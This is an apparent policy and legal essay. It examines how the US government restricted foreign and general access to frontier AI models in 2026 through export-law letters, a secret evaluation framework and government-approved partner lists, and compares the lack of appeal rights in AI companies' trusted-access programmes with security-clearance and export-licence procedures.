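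Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two legal provisions. One was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which covers military-intelligence uses and users connected with certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other was a passage of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither is an obvious basis for cutting off civilians in countries such as Norway. The department did not explain which military-intelligence uses it feared.

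Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through a review by other agencies and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications but do not have to approve an is-informed letter. The bureau could therefore act within days, but no other department had to agree that the danger was serious or that a worldwide ban was the right response.

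The partial lifting on 26 June covered only Mythos 5, and only for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, although its safeguards were stricter. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials mainly worried about who was using the models, since they could check a short list of organisations but not the general public. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) dates the return of public access to Fable 5 to 30 June, while other accounts give 1 July.

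### Whether access to a model is an export

To justify the letter under export law, the government had to show that something controlled had reached a foreign person. A nurse in Toronto who asks Claude a question receives only an answer. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers whether the controlled item could be the model's parameters, its answers or the access itself.

A model's parameters fit export law best because they are the technology. But the nurse never receives them, so a rule limited to parameters would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might be best able to repair the safeguards that worried the government.

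The models' answers are a more promising basis for controlling users. The regulations define technology as information necessary for tasks such as developing or using a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. If a model told a foreign user how to build one, the answer might count as an export. However, the letter named the two models without identifying any particular kind of answer, and most foreign users' requests to Fable 5 had nothing to do with cyberattacks.

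Access is the weakest basis. A "deemed export" requires a release of technology or source code to a foreign person. In 2016 the export bureau said that potential access is not a release if it does not reveal the underlying technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing, in which customers use software on someone else's machines, as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* to extend export law to remote use by foreigners, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already applied.

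The Harvard Law Review essay considers the government's best reply, which relies on distillation. A rival laboratory can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access might eventually transfer some of the technology. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the deemed export rules still don't cover finished programs. It is hard to see why slow, partial copying should count as a release for AI models but not for other software.

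Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but he wrote that the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter made the government's position look weaker, because the department had cited a rule about particular users and countries to justify a ban on all foreigners. One customer had sued, but no court had ruled on the point by the time the restrictions ended.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

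On 26 June, the day Anthropic regained permission to offer Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The administration had approved about 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. OpenAI called this a temporary step and said that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model, according to Politico reporting cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. It paused the release at the White House's request, in consultation with the offices of the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed the release with Commerce Secretary Howard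 Lutnick two days earlier.

Nobody announced a legal order to OpenAI. The company believed Sol was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. OpenAI accepted the limits anyway, two weeks after the same Commerce Secretary had forced its main rival's newest models offline. It also had its own reasons for caution, since it acknowledged that the model might create unforeseen risks when combined with other tools.

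The broad release followed on 9 July. The government's request had delayed it by about two weeks. Officials did not publish anything they learned during that time, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made anyone safer.

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. Executive Order 14409 had called for one within 30 days. If two power companies and an AI developer are all scanning the same program, a clearinghouse can stop them duplicating the work, confirm which flaws are real and decide which repairs are most urgent. The part of the order that calls for the clearinghouse does not give it the job of choosing who may use an AI model.

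CNBC's report that week, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, cited a source who said the government would also decide who gets access. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* took this to mean that Anthropic's Glasswing list and the list for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, would need explicit government approval. The White House official who denied approving releases also called participation voluntary.

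Neither side published a document to support its account. But Anthropic's own rules, which are better evidence than anonymous sources, state that it reviews applications for Specialized Access, its least restricted tier, jointly with the government. Officials therefore share the decision about that tier. The rules do not mention government review for the lower tiers, and there is no public evidence that officials approve every security engineer who wants to analyse malware.

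Joint review lets the company and the government combine what they know about an applicant. Intelligence agencies may know that a respectable-looking firm works for a hostile government, and the company may know that an applicant has misused an earlier model. However, a rejected applicant may not learn whether the company or the government objected, and so may not know whom to persuade.

Organisations that wanted to become trusted partners did not know much more in September. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported widespread confusion about the programme and described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America.

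### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework required by section 3 around its deadline. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, the White House went through it with invited companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those attending.

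Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly from people who were briefed on those meetings and spoke to Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, if they have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. Officials from several agencies would take part.

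They also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage shows what customers will get, whereas an early version may behave differently. But if officials find a serious problem a month before launch, the company has less time to fix it and more reason to argue that it is minor.

The framework excludes open-weight models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds because nobody can withdraw such a model after its release. Officials might reply that they cannot control models that foreign companies have already released, and that a ban on publication could violate the First Amendment. Neither is a reason to exclude American companies' open-weight models from voluntary testing before the parameters are published.

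The table compares the framework with the review of cryptography papers.

| Feature | Cryptography papers, early 1980s | AI models since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research areas chosen by the NSA after consulting technical societies | Advanced closed models, with key terms reportedly undefined |
| Rules | Public | The executive order is public, the framework is not |
| Timing | During the journal's own review | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
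| Reasons | Given as far as feasible | No public requirement |
| Second opinion | Five people, three of them not chosen by the NSA | None announced |
| If the developer or author refuses | Publication can go ahead | The law allows release, but officials have mentioned export controls |

The order requires the tests to be classified, but not the framework. Secrecy is easier to justify for the tests, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to fail them, and an attacker might learn from the results which skills to look for. Publishing the definition of a trusted partner, the deadlines for officials and the steps for raising an objection would not help an attacker much. The nuclear access permits of the 1950s similarly had public conditions for access to secret data.

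Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy also gave large companies a competitive advantage, because they had read the rules while open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. Groups from both left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, but it had not done so by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The secrecy has also prompted a lawsuit seeking the records.

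President Trump published the voluntary accord of 29 September, the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, and called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the accord raised the possibility of later turning its commitments into law.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Stan, the companies also have until the end of the month, the deadline for hiring auditors, to form a team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each company should also have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance.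 The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the published commitments determines who may use a restricted model, so those decisions still depend on the June order, the secret framework and private negotiations.

### The government's case

The government's strongest argument is that the danger is real. By June, Anthropic had withheld one model because it could attack software, and in September OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber rating. A company with a flawed safeguard also has a commercial reason to keep its product on sale while it investigates. Officials do not have that incentive, and they may have intelligence about attackers that no company can see.

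Rozenshtein summarised an account of the Fable 5 dispute by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the administration first asked Anthropic either to fix a weakness that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found in the safeguards or to withdraw the model. By his account, it used export law only after the company refused. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. He said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such evaluations.

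Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. It had reviewed a demonstration that revealed a few minor, previously known flaws, and found that other public models could discover them too. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, examined an analysis of Amazon's research and agreed that it showed no risk that other public models did not also pose. The government did not publish its own assessment. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic on this weakness, though officials may have had information they could not release.

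The companies do not object to government control in principle. Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* noted. In its statement on the letter, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. An OpenAI executive told Politico that no laboratory should decide such things alone.

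Speed is another point in the government's favour. An agency that writes a general rule normally publishes a draft and invites comments, which can take months, while an is-informed letter takes effect at once. Officials need some power of this kind in case a public model turns out to give attackers serious help. An emergency explains why they might act before giving full reasons, but not why they published none after it had passed.

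### Licensing without a statute

Critics on the left and right rejected the government's claim that the system is voluntary. In *What Should Be Done*, published the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, the Foundation for American Innovation (2026) called the system a "de facto involuntary" licensing regime. The Center for American Progress reached a similar conclusion in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

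Kessler's testimony supports them. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June order. Under the scheme's rules, a cryptographer in 1981 could ignore the NSA's advice and publish her paper. An AI company that ignores officials has to consider whether it will receive a letter like the one Anthropic received. The process is voluntary under the text of the order, but calling it voluntary is misleading about the choice a company faces.

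According to Just Security's analysis, the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory licence without a statute, and the order does not cite one. Congress would have to pass such a statute, which would probably contain standards that a company could use in court. An informal request, by contrast, gives a company no formal decision to challenge, although the law sets some limits on informal pressure. Bills before Congress would create a formal process.

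The lack of standards also leaves room for favouritism. Suppose two equally competent security firms want to become trusted partners, and one employs a former White House official. Without published criteria, the other firm cannot show that it deserved the place more, and honest officials cannot easily show that they chose fairly. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection. That is sensible advice for a client, but a small software maintainer has no lawyer in Washington to help it do the same.

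Favouritism can also benefit the AI companies that take part. They help design the framework and gain official approval for a market that smaller rivals may struggle to enter. This may help explain why they cooperate with a process that some of them have criticised. There is no public proof that officials have chosen any trusted partner for political reasons, but the secrecy would make such a choice very hard to detect.

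### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

People who suspect political motives point to an earlier quarrel over military use of Claude. Anthropic's contracts banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" instead, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March he formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply chain risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

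After the export letter in June, Hegseth publicly celebrated the Pentagon's earlier decision to expel Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans then to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. Both facts made the letter look like part of a campaign against Anthropic. Two weeks after the letter, officials also limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which weakens that theory. Still, OpenAI negotiated before its launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw products already in use.

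Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

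The appeals court's decision concerns what the Pentagon and its contractors may use in military work. It gives officials no power to choose Anthropic's other customers. But to give another organisation access to its least restricted models, the company now needs the cooperation of an administration it has fought in court. If the government turned down a hospital or a foreign security agency, neither Anthropic nor the applicant could check the refusal against a published standard.

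## Refusals, removals and appeals

If the Pentagon refuses an engineer a security clearance, the engineer can demand written reasons and a hearing. OpenAI's published terms include neither right for researchers the company keeps out of its cyber programme. Defence contractors' employees won these rights only after one of them lost his career because of evidence he never saw.

### William Greene's clearance

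William Greene joined the Engineering and Research Corporation in 1937 as a junior engineer, became its general manager, and designed a rocket launcher that the Navy used for years. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) recounts how a military board revoked his clearances in 1951 because he had reportedly associated with Communists and visited the Russian embassy. He told an appeal board that the suspected Communists were friends of his former wife, and that he had gone to embassies to sell his company's products. Senior colleagues and military officers supported him. The government called no witnesses, but the appeal board's questions showed that it was relying on confidential reports. The board believed Greene and cleared him for Secret work.

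In 1953 the Defense Secretary abolished both boards. The Navy Secretary then reviewed Greene's file and, without a hearing, told the company to keep him away from classified Navy projects. The company had no other work for a man in his position, so it let him go. When the company asked for a meeting, the Navy replied that further discussion would "serve no useful purpose". Greene, who had earned $18,000 a year, found work as an architectural draughtsman for about $4,400.

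Greene got another hearing in 1954 and lost. Officials read him statements from unnamed old friends, one of whom thought he had picked up his wife's "wild theories". Greene could not question these people. Clearance board members normally did not meet them either, and read an investigator's summary instead.

Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when the government seriously injures someone based on disputed facts, it must disclose its evidence so that the person has a chance to show it is untrue. But the Court decided the case on the narrower ground that neither Congress nor the President had authorised the Pentagon to run a programme without the usual safeguards, without ruling that the Constitution gave Greene this right. In 1964 the Court ruled that the government owed him his lost pay.

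President Eisenhower supplied the missing authority in 1960 by signing Executive Order 10865, which still governs contractors' clearances. Under the order, reprinted in *EO 10865 Amended*, officials generally cannot make a refusal final until they have given the applicant written reasons, "as comprehensive and detailed as the national security permits", and a chance to reply under oath. The order also provides for a hearing. It allows some evidence from secret informants, but in those cases only the Secretary of Defense can make a final decision against the applicant, after personally reviewing the record.

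### Appealing a refusal today

Suppose a contractor's software engineer has fallen behind on her debts. If officials cannot find that giving her a security clearance is "clearly consistent with the national interest," they send her a statement of reasons, according to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA)'s *Industrial Security Clearance Program*. DOHA hears contractors' cases, and it can also order more investigation or send her written questions under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 155*.

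She has 20 days to answer each allegation under oath and ask for a hearing (Jones, *DOHA Hearings*). If she misses the deadline, DOHA can close the case and revoke any clearance she holds. At the hearing, usually a video call, a government lawyer must support the disputed facts with "substantial evidence", which can fall short of showing that they are probably true. She must then persuade the judge that the facts do not make her a risk. The judge is a Pentagon lawyer with no power to summon witnesses, so a manager whose testimony would help her can decline to appear.

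If the judge rules against her, she has 15 days to notify a three-member Appeal Board. The board reviews the decision for errors and accepts no new evidence, such as a bank statement she forgot to submit. She must wait a year from the judge's decision before she can be considered again, and then an employer has to submit the application. If she wins, she can claim lost earnings only if the Pentagon's gross negligence was the main cause of the loss. The Pentagon doesn't pay her lawyer whether she wins or loses.

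This process is flawed because the Pentagon employs both the judge and the lawyer arguing against the person appealing. But that person learns the allegations, can answer them, and gets a written decision from someone who did not make the original decision.

### Department of the Navy v. Egan

Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a base in Washington State that repaired nuclear-armed submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and gun offences, two earlier convictions he had left off a form, and past drinking problems. Every job at the base required a clearance, so he lost his job. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees.

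In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to three that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not consider whether the Navy was right to deny Egan a clearance. The board could check only whether his job required one, whether the Navy had denied it, whether the Navy had followed the required procedure and whether it could have moved him to another post. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that no one has a "right" to a clearance, and that officials predicting a person's future behaviour should err "on the side of denials" if they must err.

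Lawyers have often read the decision more broadly. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) points out that the case was originally about what Congress meant in a statute, although executive officials cite it to claim sweeping presidential powers. Later in 1988 the Supreme Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to bring constitutional claims, which suggested that courts could still hear a complaint of religious discrimination, for example. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* describes whether courts can hear such claims as a recurring source of confusion. A man who had sued the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency asked the Supreme Court to settle the question, but the Court did not take his case.

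Blackmun reasonably argued that judges are poorly placed to predict who will leak, but he also relied on the procedure Egan had already received. The Navy had told Egan its reasons, let him inspect the evidence and reply, given him a written decision and allowed an internal appeal. It had kept paying him until it removed him. Courts can more reasonably stay out of a decision when the agency has examined it twice, so *Egan* gives little support to an agency or company that offers no internal appeal.

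### How often appeals succeed

No official figure shows how often applicants are refused or how often they successfully challenge a refusal. *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a guide from a recruitment site, reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency decided 836,461 cases in fiscal 2021 and denied or revoked 1,810 clearances. That is about one in 460, but the total mixes different kinds of cases, and some applicants withdraw before a formal refusal. Financial problems are the most common issue, and were a factor in 378 of the 486 contractor denials in 2017.

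Hakamaa, a former background investigator who writes for the website ClearanceJobs, reported that the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) had published summaries of 627 appeal cases, apparently for 2025, a quarter fewer than the year before. Most of the applicants lost, but these are people who took their cases to a judge. DOHA produces no written decision when a case ends earlier because the applicant's answer was convincing. By early August, DOHA had posted 69 Appeal Board decisions for 2026.

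Applicants sometimes win clearance hearings. The Department of Energy runs its own hearings and publishes each result with the judge's name. Its *Summary of Decisions* (2026) for the last week of July includes two wins, one in a case about alcohol and criminal conduct and one in a case about money.

Appeals are slow. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 25-01118* (2026), an applicant with financial problems received the reasons on 21 November 2025, lost before a judge on 28 April 2026 and got the Appeal Board's decision on 22 June, seven months after receiving the reasons. Applicants waited ten and a half months in the same office's *Appeal Board Decision* (2025) and eleven months in its *ISCR Case No. 25-00026* (2026). Three cases are too few to establish an average, and better figures are hard to find. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that 86% of the agencies'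 data it analysed on clearance times were inaccurate.

### Bernstein's encryption program

An exporter who is refused a licence has weaker rights, even when the export is a piece of writing. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. American rules restricted the export of encryption but not of hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short string of characters. Bernstein thought this absurd, because anyone could easily build encryption out of a hash function, and Snuffle showed how in less than four printed pages. The program left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until a user added one.

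Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish his program. The department said he needed one for the program, for an academic paper about it and for his instructions in plain English. He sued in February 1995. That June, the department said it had never meant to restrict the paper.

The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) upheld his challenge by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code (the form of a program that people write and read) to explain ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. A licence requirement for publishing it was therefore a prior restraint. She took her test from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court had struck down a state's system for censoring films. It requires three safeguards:

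- The official must decide within a short, fixed time.
- A court must be able to review the decision promptly.
- The official, not the speaker, must go to court and prove that the speech may be suppressed.

The export rules gave officials 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could appeal within the Commerce Department, which only had to answer "within a reasonable time". No court could review the final decision. The rules therefore failed the first two requirements, which was enough to make them unconstitutional, so Fletcher did not decide whether the third applied.

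She also objected to the standard for granting a licence, which was whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests. A standard that vague would make even a court appeal nearly useless, because a judge would have nothing definite to compare the decision with. The same objection applies to the government's unpublished framework for choosing trusted partners.

The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the circuit's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999) withdrew Fletcher's opinion. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein argued that they were still too burdensome, but in 2003 the trial judge ruled that he no longer had standing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department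 of Justice*. No court has to follow Fletcher's account of what a licence applicant is owed, though it is detailed and persuasive.

### Junger v. Daley

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export the printed textbook chapter containing such code but needed a licence to post the programs online. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that code mainly performs tasks and only occasionally expresses ideas.

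In April 2000 the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back so that the trial judge could consider the relaxed rules.

*Junger* remains good law in those states, unlike the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, but it gives an applicant less protection. The court recognised that code is speech but did not decide what procedure the government must follow before restricting it. It also accepted that the government may regulate what code does if the regulation serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. An Ohio programmer who wants to publish an exploit can rely on *Junger* to get a hearing in court, but not to claim a 90-day limit or any other deadline.

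When the Commerce Department plans to refuse an export licence, it normally notifies the applicant in advance and allows 20 days to respond. If it then refuses the licence, the applicant can appeal within the department. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. An applicant can still argue in court that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but usually not that it merely misjudged the risk.

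### Legion LegalTech's suit

Users received no notice when the June directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, had built its software for lawyers around Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, so it would have had difficulty even if Anthropic had been able to keep the models on for Americans.

Legion sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that it asked the court to cancel the directive and planned to ask for a temporary order suspending it. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company in a fast-moving market cannot catch up after falling behind. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed a contractual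 right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act.

The suit suggested that someone other than an AI company could challenge such an order, because Legion could point to a contract and to work its staff could no longer do. Other users were less likely to get a hearing. The directive also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models.

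The government restored public access to Fable 5 about a week after Legion filed, and no court appears to have ruled on the directive since. A judge will usually dismiss a case when there is nothing left to order. Legion could argue that the government might do the same again, and officials' talk of having export tools available would support that argument. But a company that has its model back has less reason to keep paying lawyers. Bernstein's case ended without a final ruling on his main complaint after the government changed the rules. Officials can avoid an adverse precedent this way, and the next person they refuse has to bring the same challenge from the start.

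### What the companies' terms promise

OpenAI's terms for organisations in Trusted Access for Cyber list several grounds for removal, including giving false answers on the application, sharing login details, and using the model for unauthorised break-ins, data theft or malware. Customers can understand and follow these rules.

Another clause makes the list much less important, because it lets OpenAI take any action it considers necessary to protect its services "or its business", including ending access. A customer could therefore obey every rule and still lose access. The same clause allows milder measures, such as asking for more documents or adding conditions. The terms don't require OpenAI to warn the customer, explain its decision or hear a reply.

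On the programme's help page, OpenAI tells applicants that approval is not automatic and lists what it considers. The June 2026 version included no deadline for a decision, no promise of reasons and no way to appeal. People already in the programme had more recourse. If the misuse filter blocked legitimate work, they could send support staff the exact message, the time and a short description of the task, and ask them to investigate.

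One refused applicant described his experience on OpenAI's forum, under the title *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. He worked in security for a large company and already belonged to Anthropic's programme. He passed the identity check, but then saw a message on OpenAI's page that his identity "couldn't be verified" or his account was ineligible. A support employee replied that staff could not override the result or explain it, and that the process "does not support retries or appeals".

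The applicant suspected a software fault because the page had displayed a message to try again and a colleague had got in after several attempts. After he complained a second time, support moved the matter to a private ticket and promised to keep reviewing it. This is one man's account, so it can't establish how often this happens. The employee's reply is better evidence of the company's rule, and the later offer of a review suggests that persistent people can sometimes get around it. If only persistent people discover that they can appeal, the process is unfair to everyone who believed the first answer.

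Anthropic does somewhat better. It publishes target times and general grounds for refusal, and a rejected individual may reapply after seven days. For someone who forgot a document, reapplying may work as well as an appeal and be much faster than going through DOHA. Reapplying helps less if the applicant does not know what went wrong, because she may send the same application again. Anthropic also keeps the power to remove people at its sole discretion.

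Companies have some good reasons for saying little. A criminal who learns which detail exposed his forged passport will fix it next time. A published right of appeal would also attract hopeless cases, and an unhappy customer might sue over any step the company missed. These reasons justify short explanations and a simple appeal, but not a refusal to review a decision that a software fault may have caused.

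### Why the Constitution does not usually help

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. Neither amendment binds a private company, so if OpenAI removes a researcher without a hearing, her rights come from her contract and ordinary statutes.

Courts make exceptions under the state action doctrine when the government is behind a private decision. The Supreme Court has found state action where officials compelled the decision, where they acted jointly with the company, and where the company did a job that traditionally only governments do. Government approval or regulation of a company is not enough. A refusal by Anthropic on its own judgement would almost certainly not qualify, but a refusal for its Specialized Access tier might, because it reviews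 that tier jointly with the government. OpenAI's restriction of GPT-5.6 to customers the administration had approved came even closer to state action.

Even then, the applicant would have to show that she had lost something the Constitution protects. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that a person has property in a benefit only if the law or a contract entitles her to it. A first-time applicant to an AI programme has no such entitlement. A customer whose paid access ends before the contract expires has a better argument, unless the contract lets the company end it at will.

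Someone who suspects informal pressure can also sue the officials. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressured insurers to drop it. She had reportedly told Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated offences if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment, because officials may not use threats against a private company to punish someone else's speech. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

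*Vullo* would help a researcher who lost access after criticising the administration if officials had threatened the company, but not one whom officials considered a security risk for reasons unrelated to speech. The researcher would also have to prove that officials caused her loss of access. A month after *Vullo*, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court turned away social media users who blamed the government for the removal of their posts, because they had not shown that officials rather than the platforms had caused it. A rejected applicant to a jointly reviewed programme has the same difficulty, since she may be unable to find out who objected.

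### One researcher, refused everywhere

Nasrin, an invented example, was born in Iran, holds a US green card and lives in Ohio. She works alone, finding software flaws for rewards.

Nasrin cannot apply for a security clearance because she has no employer to sponsor her and is not a citizen. Nobody has formally refused her, so there is nothing to appeal. If she became a citizen and a contractor sponsored her, officials might worry about her parents in Tehran. The *Egan* opinion gives close relatives in a hostile country as an example of a reason for refusal unrelated to conduct. If officials refused her, she would get written reasons and a hearing at which she could explain how rarely she is in contact with her parents.

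Nasrin, a green-card holder, might write a network-testing tool and need a licence to sell it to a client abroad. If the Commerce Department proposed to refuse the licence, she could reply and then appeal within the department. Export rules normally treat green-card holders like citizens, so her birthplace would not stop an American colleague from showing her controlled technology. The June directive, as Anthropic described it, covered "any foreign national", which on its face included her. Only Anthropic received the directive letter, and Nasrin had no chance to reply.

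She then applies to OpenAI as an individual. Her passport and green card spell her surname differently, and the identity check fails. Support staff tell her they cannot say why it failed and that she cannot appeal. At Anthropic she can try again after a week, but she might submit the same two documents.

If a company rejected Nasrin because of her Iranian ancestry, it would violate the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which forbids racial discrimination in making contracts. The Supreme Court has read the law to cover ancestry. Nasrin would have to prove that the company would otherwise have accepted her, which is very difficult when it gives no reason. Written reasons would help her enforce a right she already has.

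How much procedure she deserves depends on what is at stake. For government decisions, the Supreme Court usually applies the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical file, and he argued that they should have held a hearing first. The Court weighed three things: the importance of what he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the cost to the government. It ruled against him, mainly because doctors' reports usually settled such cases and he could have a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won. The test does not bind companies, but it is a sensible guide for designing an appeal.

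Nasrin's loss is smaller than Greene's because she can still use weaker models or another company's. Her loss would grow if every company with a strong model refused her. The risk of a mistake is high because software that compares names makes errors with transliterated ones. Telling her that the names did not match would probably get the mistake fixed in a day, and a hearing with witnesses would add almost nothing.

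The answer changes if the company refuses her because of a tip that she sells exploits to criminals. A tip can be as unreliable as the gossip about Greene, and she cannot disprove an accusation she has not heard. She would need a summary of the allegation that leaves out the informant's identity, and a reviewer who did not make the first decision.

If she is already in the programme when the tip arrives, the company can reasonably suspend her at once, since a dishonest user might do serious damage within hours. *Mathews* supports suspending her before she is heard, as long as the hearing follows soon.

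| Decision | Reasons | Wait | Who reviews it | What the person can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's clearance | Written, as detailed as secrecy permits | 7 to 11 months in three recent cases | A Pentagon judge, then a board of three | The clearance, and lost pay only after gross negligence |
| Export licence | Notice before refusal | "A reasonable time" for an appeal | A senior Commerce official | The licence, with limited help from courts |
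| OpenAI's Trusted Access | None promised | No retries or appeals, according to support staff | Nobody named | Nothing promised |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | General grounds published | Seven days before an individual may reapply | Anthropic, on a new application | Access |
| Joint review by Anthropic and the government | No published duty to explain | No target time | Nobody named | Possibly a suit against officials |

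### What a basic appeal would cost a company

A company could meet most of these needs with two promises. It would tell everyone it refuses or removes which requirement they failed, using a sentence from a standard list. It would also let them reply once and have a different employee decide within ten working days. Suspended users would stay suspended until that decision.

The companies do not publish how many people they refuse, so any estimate of the cost of reviewing refusals is a guess. Suppose a company refuses 10,000 applicants in a year, 3,000 of them ask for a review, and each review takes two hours of an employee's time at $150 an hour. The reviews would take 6,000 hours, the work of three or four people, and cost $900,000. Anthropic's fund for open-source security, by comparison, is worth $35 million in credits. The reviews would cost more if many cases needed investigation rather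 than a second look at a document, but a company that sells these models worldwide could afford even five times as much.

The larger drawback of giving reasons is that they may teach attackers how the checks work. The 1960 executive order offers a usable compromise, since it requires reasons only as detailed as security permits. A company could tell Nasrin that her two documents did not match, without describing how the software compares names. If it suspected a forgery, it could tell her only that it could not confirm her identity, and let the second reviewer see the full file.

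A company that shares decisions with the government should also tell a refused applicant whether officials objected, unless they can show that this would expose an investigation. This would take only a sentence, and the applicant would know whether to complain to the company or look for a lawyer to challenge the government.

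## Testing whether a restriction still works, and lifting it

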